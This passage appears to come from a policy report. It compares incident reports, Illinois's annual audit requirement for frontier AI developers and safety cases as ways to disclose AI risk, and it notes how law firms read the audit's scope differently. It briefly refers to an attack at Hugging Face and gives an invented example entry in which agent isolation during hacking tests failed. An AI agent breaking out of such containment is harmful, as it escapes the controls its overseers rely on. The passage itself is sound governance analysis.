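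Incident reports also have limits. They come after the harm, cover only what the law defines as an incident, and depend on the developer noticing that something happened. Under Strauss and colleagues' idea of reporting AI incidents through the SEC, a serious harm to people other than the company's investors may not qualify if the test is whether the incident matters to those investors.

Audits can show whether a company's statements are true, but only Illinois, of the three states, requires them. A large frontier developer has to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets access to the material it needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The TNFD has no such check on the metrics that companies withhold as commercially sensitive.

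Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a wider check of the act's obligations and the company's internal controls. On the narrower reading, a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer has to publish only a high-level summary, so the public will see less than the auditor does.

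For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, each of these tools would probably do more than a yearly template. A safety case has the best chance of preventing the attack, an incident report can warn others quickly, and an audit can reveal that a promised safeguard doesn't exist. All three also depend more on legal force than on a shared set of headings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites earlier research on climate and cybersecurity, which found that companies often played down their risks until regulators made them disclose more.

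A template could still help readers find and compare the results, because the other documents are scattered and each covers only one model, one incident or one set of rules. Under risk management, a developer could list its safety cases, who approved them and which incidents had since contradicted them. A reader would learn more from an entry like this invented one than from a page about the board's commitment to safety: "Isolation of agents during hacking tests: approved in March, failed in July, revised in August, not yet audited."
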